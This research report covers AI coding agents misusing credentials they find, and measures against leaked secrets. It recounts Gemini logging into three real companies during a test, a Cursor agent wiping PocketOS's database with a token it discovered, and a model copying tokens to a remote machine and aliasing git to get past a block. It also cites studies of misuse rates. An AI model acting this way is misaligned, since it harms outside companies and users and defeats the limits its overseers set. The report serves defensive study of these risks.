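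The accounts may be compatible, since "public information" could include logins in public repositories. But someone who read only Google's statement would think the model had guessed its way into all three. The Journal's account is more detailed, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google has confirmed details of it. So it is safer to count two cases in which Gemini used credentials it had found.

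Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* seems to describe four cases because it lists the shared company name and the guessed password as separate incidents. The other reports describe them as one incident.

Google says the model stopped in all three cases after realising that it had reached real companies, and Gemini reportedly took no data. But by then it had already gone through all three steps, since it had to log in before it could recognise where it was. Once somebody else has logged in with a credential, its owner has a security breach to investigate, even if the intruder leaves quickly.

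Outsiders have only Google's word that the model stopped and why. Google and Irregular have named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini, though Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that it wasn't the latest model. Google learned of the breaches from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened, and confirmed them publicly only in September, when the Journal asked. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had kept quiet because there was no damage and that it compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because these three companies hadn't invited anyone to test their systems.

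### The deleted database at PocketOS

The best-known case from ordinary work happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in a social media post. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging (testing) environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

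To do that, the agent needed a Railway token, so it looked for one. According to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise, it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The company had created this token only to add and remove custom web domains. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes it as a root-level token, meaning it also permitted far more drastic operations. The agent then deleted the production database and its backups with a single command. There is no sign that it tested the token first, so the deletion itself showed that the token worked.

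The press accounts agree with each other, but they all seem to go back to Crane. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry has "reportedly" in its title and cites press reports as its source for the use of the token. Crane's account of where the token was is believable because it reflects badly on his own company. He is less neutral about blame. A press report collected by the database quotes his complaint of "systemic failures" at his technology providers, and a founder who has just lost his customers' data has reason to emphasise other people's mistakes.

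Crane also says that the agent, when asked to explain itself, wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. This adds little evidence about why it acted, because a model will usually produce an explanation when asked, and the explanation need not match what led to the command.

### Cases in the companies' system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known problems. Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor how their own staff use the models, which could reveal credential use that planned tests would miss. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes examples from two system cards from 2026.

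OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol mentions cases in which the model "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". In one, the user had asked the model only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports rare attempts to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. In Lim and Neo's example, the model avoided a block on the `git` command by defining another name for it.

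Only the OpenAI example involves credentials. The model may well have had legitimate access to those tokens, but it put them on another machine without permission. This differs from taking a stranger's login, but the result is similar because the tokens end up somewhere their owner doesn't expect them and wouldn't think to look after a leak. The examples show that such behaviour occurs in real work at an AI company, but not how often, since they are individual cases from a large amount of traffic.

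### A colleague's token in a nearby file

Lim and Neo's own experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of the problem in ordinary coding work. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset and cut each one off at a suitable point. A second AI model, the auditor, then continued the session by playing the user and making up the results of the commands that the tested model ran. Because the earlier part of each session was real, the tested model had fewer clues that it was being tested.

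In one scenario, the user asks the agent to push its changes to the repository and open a pull request, but the service rejects the agent's own credential. A nearby file contains a named colleague's working credential, so the agent could finish the job under the colleague's identity. Lim and Neo ran the same 100 sessions of this scenario on each of three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models misused the colleague's credential in between one and six of every 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often.

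The differences between the models may be chance, but all three used the credential at least once. With one case in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 5%, and with six in 100, from about 2% to 13%. The totals include any sessions in which the agent never opened the file, so the share that used the credential after seeing it could be higher.

The test seems realistic by Lim and Neo's measures. When they asked a model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose the continued sessions over other real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that the auditor had invented from scratch. In five of the 900 runs, which include two other scenarios, the tested model's remarks suggested that it might suspect a test, but it never said so outright. However, each run had at most three exchanges after the cut, so the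 agents had less time to get frustrated than in a long session. None of the three models was from Anthropic, so the results can't be applied directly to the kind of agent PocketOS was using.

Even if agents misuse credentials in only a few per cent of the sessions where they have the chance, companies with many agents should expect some cases. Suppose that a company has 500 developers, and that each has ten sessions a year in which the agent's credential fails and a colleague's is close by. At a rate of 1% to 6%, agents would misuse a colleague's credential in 50 to 300 of those 5,000 sessions. The ten sessions are an assumption, and the true number could be much lower or higher.

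### Does the agent know whose credential it is?

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) reports much higher rates in a different setting. Its agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and shared a memory of 763 past logins from different users. When an agent serving one user looked up a login, the memory returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the agent needed, but the agents rarely acted on these credentials.

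In a harder test, the researchers removed the user's own credential from memory and presented a single credential from somebody else as the user's record. Seven agents used that credential in 80% to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Some of these runs passed the official check for completing the task, so a company that measured only task completion wouldn't have noticed the problem.

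These are not coding tasks, and the 80% to 94% comes from a test in which the agents had misleading information. The study is more useful for explaining why the rates in other tests differ. In Lim and Neo's scenario, the credential had a colleague's name on it, and the models used it in at most 6% of sessions. In the memory experiment, the credential looked like the user's own, and the models nearly always used it. A password in an old configuration file falls between these cases, because it often has no owner's name on it but is in a project the user is working on.

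### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

Most of the cases above come from hacking evaluations, where the model's task is to get into a system, so the exercise may reward it for using a login it has found. The companies also remove some safeguards to measure what the models can do. OpenAI says the models in the July incident ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews of its released products. It later found that the usual ChatGPT software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation more than a hundredfold.

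The hundredfold figure covers attacks on infrastructure, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a measure of credential use. It also describes the effect of ChatGPT's setup, and many coding agents run on laptops with different instructions. But it is a good reason not to treat behaviour in hacking evaluations as typical.

Few studies measure this in ordinary work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only one paper in its category for agents that take unrequested actions on harmless tasks. In that paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran four coding tools with various models on 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs in total. They counted an action as overeager if the prompt hadn't authorised it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive place such as the `.ssh` folder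 or the shell's history. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models they tested in all four tools.

| Tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

These rates cover all kinds of overreach, including deleting files and changing settings as well as collecting credentials. The credential actions that the researchers list all involve reading or searching, such as opening a `.env` file or scanning the shell's history for passwords. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether agents notice credentials than of whether they use them. Collecting credentials wasn't among the most common kinds of overreach in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, but it was one of the three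 most common when OpenHands ran with GLM-4.6.

The rates are also somewhat too high. Qu and colleagues checked 50 runs by hand and found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms, all of one type unrelated to credentials. The check covered 24 types of overreach, though, so it averaged only about two runs per type. The researchers had also switched off the permission prompts that would normally interrupt some of these actions.

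*SNARE*, which builds on this work, reports overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. This rate is probably higher than in everyday tasks, because *SNARE* searches adaptively for scenarios that provoke overreach.

Companies would struggle to measure agents' credential use in their own systems, because when an agent logs in with a developer's token, the service attributes the login to the developer. Ganesan lists this lack of attribution to the agent among four kinds of failure in incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. A company could look for credential use in the agents' transcripts, but it would have to keep them and know which credentials the user had meant the agent to have.

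The commands saved in Claude Code's settings files are a partial record of ordinary use. Apiiro and GitGuardian found passwords or tokens in some of them, which shows that agents regularly handle credentials in their work. Cybernews points out that an agent can't run a database migration, for example, without the relevant login. A user's approval of a command doesn't prove that the user meant the agent to have the credential, because people who see many prompts may stop reading them closely. The files also don't show whether the user gave the agent the credential or the agent found it in another file, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents use credentials that nobody gave them.

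### Mistaken scope, misalignment or poor hygiene

Google attributes the Gemini incidents to the model mistaking the scope of its task. On this view, an agent uses a credential because it wrongly believes it is allowed into the account. The memory experiment is the best evidence for this. When the researchers put the owner's name in or before each credential and kept everything else the same, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. When they named the wrong owner, most of the misuse came back. The agents were apparently willing to respect other people's accounts if they could tell whose they were.

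Qu and colleagues found something similar with a statement in the prompt of what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code with GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the overeager rate from zero to 17.1% on 76 scenarios, and the rate also rose with the other two models. They conclude that the agents had been matching their actions to the text of the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. In the full benchmark, where the scenarios varied in more ways, the effect shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the first result probably depends a lot on the choice of scenarios.

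Mistaken scope can't explain everything. The credential in Lim and Neo's scenario belonged to a named colleague, and all three models still misused it at least once. The shared name explains why Gemini targeted one real company, but the logins it found in public repositories belonged to others. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent could get around a file's read-only protection. When they added an explicit ban on this to the project's instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. That test didn't involve credentials, but Kimi K3's behavior is hard to attribute to confusion about its limits, because the ban was in its instructions.

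The companies disagree about whether to call such behaviour misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. According to Engadget, Google told the Journal that it didn't consider the Gemini incidents misalignment because the model stopped as soon as it understood what it was doing.

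The two cases differ because OpenAI's agents went on to share what they had found. But Google's criterion depends only on what the model does after logging in, so a model could enter any number of strangers' accounts and still count as aligned if it left each time it recognised its mistake. A stricter criterion would require the model to check that an account is part of the test before using the password. Both companies are also judging their own products, so each has a reason to prefer a milder description, such as "not misalignment" or "outlier".

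Lim and Neo use the narrower term "overeagerness" for surprising or reckless actions that a model takes while pursuing the user's goal. They distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, where a model pursues goals of its own. The term fits PocketOS well, as the agent was apparently trying to fix the problem it faced. It also fits the 13 May case, in which the agent was trying to get a file that its task required. An agent can therefore do serious damage with a found credential without any hostile aim.

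A third view is that these incidents mostly result from people storing and managing credentials carelessly. A columnist for SC Media argues that in two of the Gemini cases the model found a working login in a public repository and used it, as anyone could have. The columnist sees the real failure as leaving the login there and never revoking it. Ganesan's other three kinds of failure are also faults in how people set up systems. Agents can read credentials that work from anywhere, safeguards run inside the agent they are supposed to restrain, and credentials permit far more than the task needs. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens.

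The columnist is right that Gemini couldn't have used those logins if their owners had revoked them. PocketOS would probably still have its database if its token had worked only for web domains. But poor credential management doesn't explain why GitGuardian's model left eight credentials alone while other agents used what they found. Anyone could have used a login in a public repository, but most people who find a stranger's password don't use it, and companies rely on that restraint.

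The results from Qu and colleagues complicate all three explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. The model and the scenarios were the same, so neither careless credential storage nor the model's training can explain a difference that large. Whether an agent uses a credential it comes across probably depends as much on the software that runs the model as on the model.

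## Which measures reduce the number and the reach of exposed credentials?

Companies can try to keep credentials out of repositories, respond after a leak, or design their systems to work without long-lived credentials. They can also limit what a coding agent sees and what its own credentials permit.

### Blocking the upload

Push protection scans the commits a developer tries to upload to GitHub. If it recognises a credential, GitHub rejects the upload, and the developer has to remove the credential or override the block. A removed credential never enters the public history, although it stays in the commits on the developer's computer until the developer rewrites them.

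GitHub offered push protection to paying customers in April 2022 and to all public repositories in May 2023, and has applied it there by default since 29 February 2024. According to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), its scanning covers more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers. Organisations have to switch on detection of generic patterns, which include connection strings and private keys. GitHub recognises Google API keys but lets them through because many are harmless Maps keys. Companies have to pay for push protection in private repositories, where credentials are most common.

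Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives the best evidence of the effect of GitHub's block. The rate at which covered credential types reached public code roughly halved after the block became the default; Хакер puts the fall at 53%. The types that GitHub doesn't cover serve as a rough comparison group, and GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) found no effect on leaks of MySQL and MongoDB credentials. The block therefore probably caused much of the fall. But Truffle Security counted only credentials that still worked, so the result would look the same if providers had begun to revoke leaked tokens faster.

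Leaks of tokens with a recognisable prefix fell by about half, so Cybernews overstates the effect when it writes that the block "nearly eliminates" them. Cybernews also mislabelled the largest category in the scan, 69,041 credentials, as Google API keys with access to Gemini. They are keys for Google Cloud service accounts, according to Truffle Security's own post and Хакер. The 33,343 live Google API keys are a separate group.

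GitGuardian partly credits the block for keeping the number of credentials per repository steady but doesn't test this. The total can still rise if the number of repositories grows, and the number of active public developers on GitHub rose from 17.1 million to nearly 22.8 million in 2025.

Truffle Security's figures suggest that covered credential types became less common while uncovered types became more common, leaving the overall rate nearly level. Live credentials per million files rose slightly, from 11.09 in 2023 to 11.62 in 2025. If covered types made up 60% of the 2023 figure, roughly their share of the whole dataset, a 53% fall in those types would have cut the total to about 7.6 unless other types increased. To reach 11.62, the uncovered types would have had to nearly double, from about 4.4 to 8.5 per million files. Some of that rise is only apparent, because newer credentials have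 had less time to stop working, but developers still seem to be leaking more of the types that the default doesn't block.

The block also stops only a small part of what leaks. GitHub said it blocked "several" credentials every minute in 2024. Even five a minute would be about 2.6 million for the year, compared with the more than 39 million leaks GitHub found.

### Do providers revoke what leaks?

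When GitHub finds a credential in public code, it sends it to the company that issued it, if that company participates in GitHub's programme. Hutchings (2019) reported that GitHub had sent one billion tokens to its partners in about a year, and the programme has since grown to hundreds of issuers. GitLab's *Automatic response* describes a similar system. After a scan, a background job queries a separate service to find which of the credentials it can revoke, and that service passes each of those to its issuer.

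GitHub doesn't require its partners to revoke the credentials it reports to them, and companies respond very differently. Only one of the npm tokens in The Stack v3 still worked, whereas 54% of the keys for Google Cloud service accounts did (69,041 of 126,963), even though Google is a partner.

Revocation might therefore explain why the same scan found only 260 live GitHub tokens but 51,067 live MongoDB connection strings. The main alternative explanation is that push protection stopped GitHub tokens from being pushed.

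| Type of credential | Blocked by default? | Live in The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Yes | 260 |
| AWS access keys | Yes | 6,819 |
| SendGrid keys | Yes | 9,189 |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | Yes | 69,041 |
| Google API keys | No | 33,343 |
| MongoDB connection strings | No | 51,067 |

Blocking alone can't explain why the covered types range from 260 to 69,041 live credentials. About 63% of all the live credentials leaked before the block became the default. Developers were certainly leaking GitHub tokens then, so if those tokens had survived as well as old Google keys, the scan should have found many more than 260. Something must have invalidated them after they leaked.

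GitHub can revoke exposed GitHub tokens without another company's help because it issues them. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) extended a service that automatically revokes exposed tokens when anyone reports them, even if the tokens aren't theirs. The service covers personal tokens and the tokens that apps use on a user's behalf. The owner of a MongoDB database often chooses the password and runs the server, in which case no provider can cancel the password.

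Many of the old tokens could also have expired. GitHub removes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, and npm may have cancelled whole groups of old tokens at once. The evidence therefore supports a slightly broader explanation, that credentials stop working when their issuer is able and willing to disable them. To separate revocation after a leak from ordinary expiry, Truffle Security would need yearly counts of the GitHub tokens that no longer work.

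Issuers hesitate to revoke leaked keys because doing so can break customers' systems. AWS restricts a leaked key instead of disabling it. AWS says this prevents misuse while customers keep managing their existing resources, and it alerts them by email, in their account and through a support case. But according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, a restricted key still permits actions that could do serious damage.

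eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete leaked key pairs and that 9,308 (88%) still worked. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* applies the 88% to all 64,024 keys in the collection, which is wrong. It also reports that AWS had already restricted 929 of the keys. If all 929 were among the working pairs, AWS had restricted about one in ten of them.

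Zimmermann examined four websites where developers write and run code in the browser, including CodeSandbox and CodePen. None of them scans for credentials, blocks them or reports them to issuers, so a key in a public project stays there until its owner acts.

### How GitHub cleared its own alerts

Database passwords and most keys inside a company have no outside issuer to revoke them, so the company has to find and replace them itself. GitHub reports that it began this work with more than 20,000 alerts and closed the last of them nine months later.

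GitHub's security team first turned on scanning and push protection everywhere, without letting any team opt out, to stop the backlog growing. Then it sorted the alerts by repository, type and age. About 18,000 came from five repositories, and none of those credentials worked. They were test data, deactivated credentials and realistic fakes, which GitHub needs because it builds a scanner. The team closed these alerts in a few days and had just over 2,000 left.

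The engineers then had to find out which of the remaining credentials still worked. GitHub's scanner couldn't check this at the time, so they wrote their own test. If a service's response was unclear, they marked the credential's status as unknown. They also consulted the legal and privacy teams, because even a harmless test request uses a credential that may belong to a customer. *Hunting Living Secrets* (Omokoh, 2025) describes an automatic version of this check in Microsoft's Azure DevOps. It marks a credential as active or unknown, and a team can run it again after rotation to confirm that the old credential no longer works.

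Finding someone who could rotate each credential was harder. GitHub added the creator, creation date and scopes to alerts for its own tokens. For other credentials, people had to trace the owner, which led to a company-wide project to assign an owner to every repository. The team also wrote instructions for each type of credential, and GitHub began to judge engineering teams partly on their open alerts. It usually kept old repositories because deleting them would destroy the record that investigators need after a break-in.

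The remaining 2,000 alerts took most of the nine months, a little over 220 a month. GitHub sells the scanner it used and had the engineers who build it, so other companies may be slower. The team closed some alerts without revoking a credential, because they were false alarms, tests or approved exceptions, and GitHub doesn't say how many of the credentials were live. The count also excludes any credentials the scanner couldn't recognise.

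The CISA leak shows how a clean-up can go when nobody has made such a list. Ayrey's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked* (2026) follows the credentials in the "Private CISA" repository, which went offline on 18 May 2026. A GitHub app's private key still worked on 20 May. Ayrey found that it could read all the code in one of the agency's GitHub organisations and register new build machines there. Someone had revoked the key by 21 May, but other tokens from the repository were still active.

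### Credentials that last for one job

A build job can do without a stored key if the service it needs will accept proof of where the job is running. For cloud accounts, this arrangement is called workload identity federation. Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries such as PyPI, where Python developers publish their packages. Suppose that Larkfield, the furniture company, has a job that installs its online shop on a cloud server. The exchange works as follows:

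1. An administrator at Larkfield sets a rule with the cloud provider in advance. Jobs from the main branch of the "shop" repository may use a role that can update the shop's server and nothing else.
2. When the job starts, it asks the CI/CD service for an identity token. The service writes the names of the repository, branch and workflow into the token and signs it with its private key.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
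4. The provider uses the CI/CD service's public key to check the signature. It also checks that the token is recent and meant for this provider, and compares the details with Larkfield's rule.
5. If everything matches, the provider returns a temporary credential for that role, usually one that lasts an hour or less.

Larkfield therefore has no long-lived key that a developer could commit or leave in a container image for years. A temporary credential may still end up in a log or an image, but it soon stops working.

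Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes the kind of theft that trusted publishing prevents. On 19 March 2026, attackers released a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. The build jobs of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, installed Trivy automatically, and it stole the project's tokens for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing, there would have been no stored token to steal.

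The attackers could still have published from inside the job if it had permission to publish, because any program in a job can request the temporary credential when the job can. A company should therefore publish from a separate job that runs as little outside code as possible. An attacker with enough access can also change the rule. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 attack in which malware rewrote trust settings in AWS and Azure. Those changes remain in place even if the owner rotates every key.

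AWS calls exposed long-term credentials the top entry point in the incidents its response team sees, and advises customers to use roles and federated access instead. Published figures on adoption are indirect. Among the problems that GitGuardian flagged for customers of its credential-tracking product, 60.4% were long-lived credentials that should already have been rotated. In the survey of MCP servers that Ganesan cites, static keys were far more common than OAuth. Both findings suggest that stored keys are still normal, but neither shows what share of build jobs or packages uses the exchange. The 60.4% is a share of flagged problems, so it would stay high even if most customers had switched and only the rest still had problems.

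Ganesan also points out that workload identity fits developers' laptops poorly. A laptop has no CI/CD service to confirm its identity, and laptops are where an agent is most likely to find the developer's own credentials.

### Making the call on the agent's behalf

An agent can use a service without seeing the credential if another program, called a broker, makes the call. The agent specifies the service and the request, and the broker adds the credential outside the agent's environment. The model never receives the credential, so it can't copy the credential into a log, a new file or a message.

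On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this kind made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the sandbox where Corvic's agents work and gave it one stored connection (a "connector") at a time, for GitHub or for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The code looked for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly keep them, and in the requests it had prepared. It also called outside services that repeat back whatever they receive, to test whether the broker would add the credential to a request for the wrong address.

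All 16 of the researchers' planned checks had the expected result. One confirmed that the broker worked: the code received a normal answer from GitHub although it held no token. This check mattered because a sandbox with no internet connection could have passed most of the others. The FRED connector, however, didn't work because it was configured to send the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The key stayed secret, and the researchers counted this as a functional failure rather than a security failure.

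The researchers acknowledge that sixteen checks of a company's own product can't show how often such a broker would fail. They didn't test whether a redirect could carry the credential to another site, or what happens when someone attacks the service the connector is meant to reach. The code also followed a fixed script, so the checks didn't cover a model trying to get around the limits, whether on its own or prompted by hostile text.

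A broker stops an agent from copying a credential but doesn't limit what the agent does with the service behind it. If PocketOS had put its Railway token in a broker that passed on every request, the agent could still have deleted the database. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. Their score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because a broker doesn't reduce the permissions of the credential it holds.

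The researchers recommend that fixed rules outside the model check each request's address, type and contents, and that a person approve deletions, transfers and changes to production systems. A rule that allowed the agent to list storage volumes but not delete them would have saved PocketOS's data, provided the agent had no other way to reach Railway.

A broker protects only the credentials that someone has moved into it, so an agent may still be able to read an old password in the Git history or a token in a forgotten file. GitGuardian's 2025 report found leaked credentials in 5.1% of the repositories that used a secrets manager, slightly more than the 4.6% average for public repositories. Projects that use a secrets manager probably handle more credentials, so this doesn't mean that the tools cause leaks, but installing one doesn't remove the old copies.

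### A design modelled on passkeys

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* proposes replacing stored tokens with a method based on passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. The user's device holds a separate private key for each site and signs a challenge from the site, so the site never receives anything a thief could reuse elsewhere. Passkeys require a person to confirm each login, which an agent working alone can't do.

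In the design, a separate program on the same computer, which Ganesan calls the authenticator, keeps a different private key in secure hardware for each service the agent uses. A person first signs a mandate with their passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone.

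The authenticator signs the service's challenge only after that, and the service returns a short-lived token that works only with that key. The software that runs the agent, not the model, supplies the address of the service, so a hostile instruction can't make the authenticator sign for a fake site. The authenticator also records every action it signs or refuses, which would let a company tell an agent's logins from its developer's.

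Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no measurements of its security or convenience. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of five past incidents, including s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud, and limited the damage in the other two. This assumes that the design is in use everywhere. The design would have stopped s1ngularity from stealing credentials on a given laptop only if the laptop held no ordinary tokens. That requires every service the developer uses to accept the new method, or a broker to handle the ones that don't.

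The design also relies on people reading approval requests. Someone who receives thirty a day may start to approve them without reading them, and Ganesan leaves this question to future user studies. An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop could defeat the check that a request comes from the agent.

### Narrower tokens and separate accounts

Companies can limit an agent's access without waiting for new systems by giving it a token that permits only what the task needs. A token for one repository will usually lead the agent to no other live credentials, whereas one for a developer's entire account may lead it to a dozen. With a read-only token, the agent can't add a step to a build job that collects the credentials there.

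Narrow tokens take more work because somebody has to choose the permissions for each task and change them when the task changes. They also fail more often, and in Lim and Neo's test, agents sometimes used a colleague's credential after a login failed. The PocketOS agent also searched for a token after a credential problem. A narrow token therefore works best if the agent can't read other credentials nearby and can ask a person for more access.

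An agent can also have its own account on the computer and at each service. A separate account on a laptop keeps the agent out of the developer's home folder, where many of the live credentials are, but the developer then has to give it access to every tool and file it needs. With a separate account at a service, the company can see in the logs what the agent did and can shut it out without interrupting the developer. However, someone has to keep track of each additional account.

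A GitHub app gets its own permissions and uses short-lived tokens, which is close to what security specialists recommend for agents. But it obtains those tokens with a private key that never expires, and GitHub doesn't list such keys among the types its revocation service accepts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* reports that GitGuardian found 4,802 leaked private keys alongside an app ID, and that 474 of them still worked.

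About 72% of the apps behind the working keys could read private code, 207 could change it, and 44 could administer a whole organisation. Most of the apps (59%) were installed only once, which suggests they were small internal tools that their owners had probably forgotten. In April 2025, a key for an app belonging to an organisation called "cdcent" leaked in a repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GitGuardian reported it on 4 September, and the owners revoked it two weeks later.
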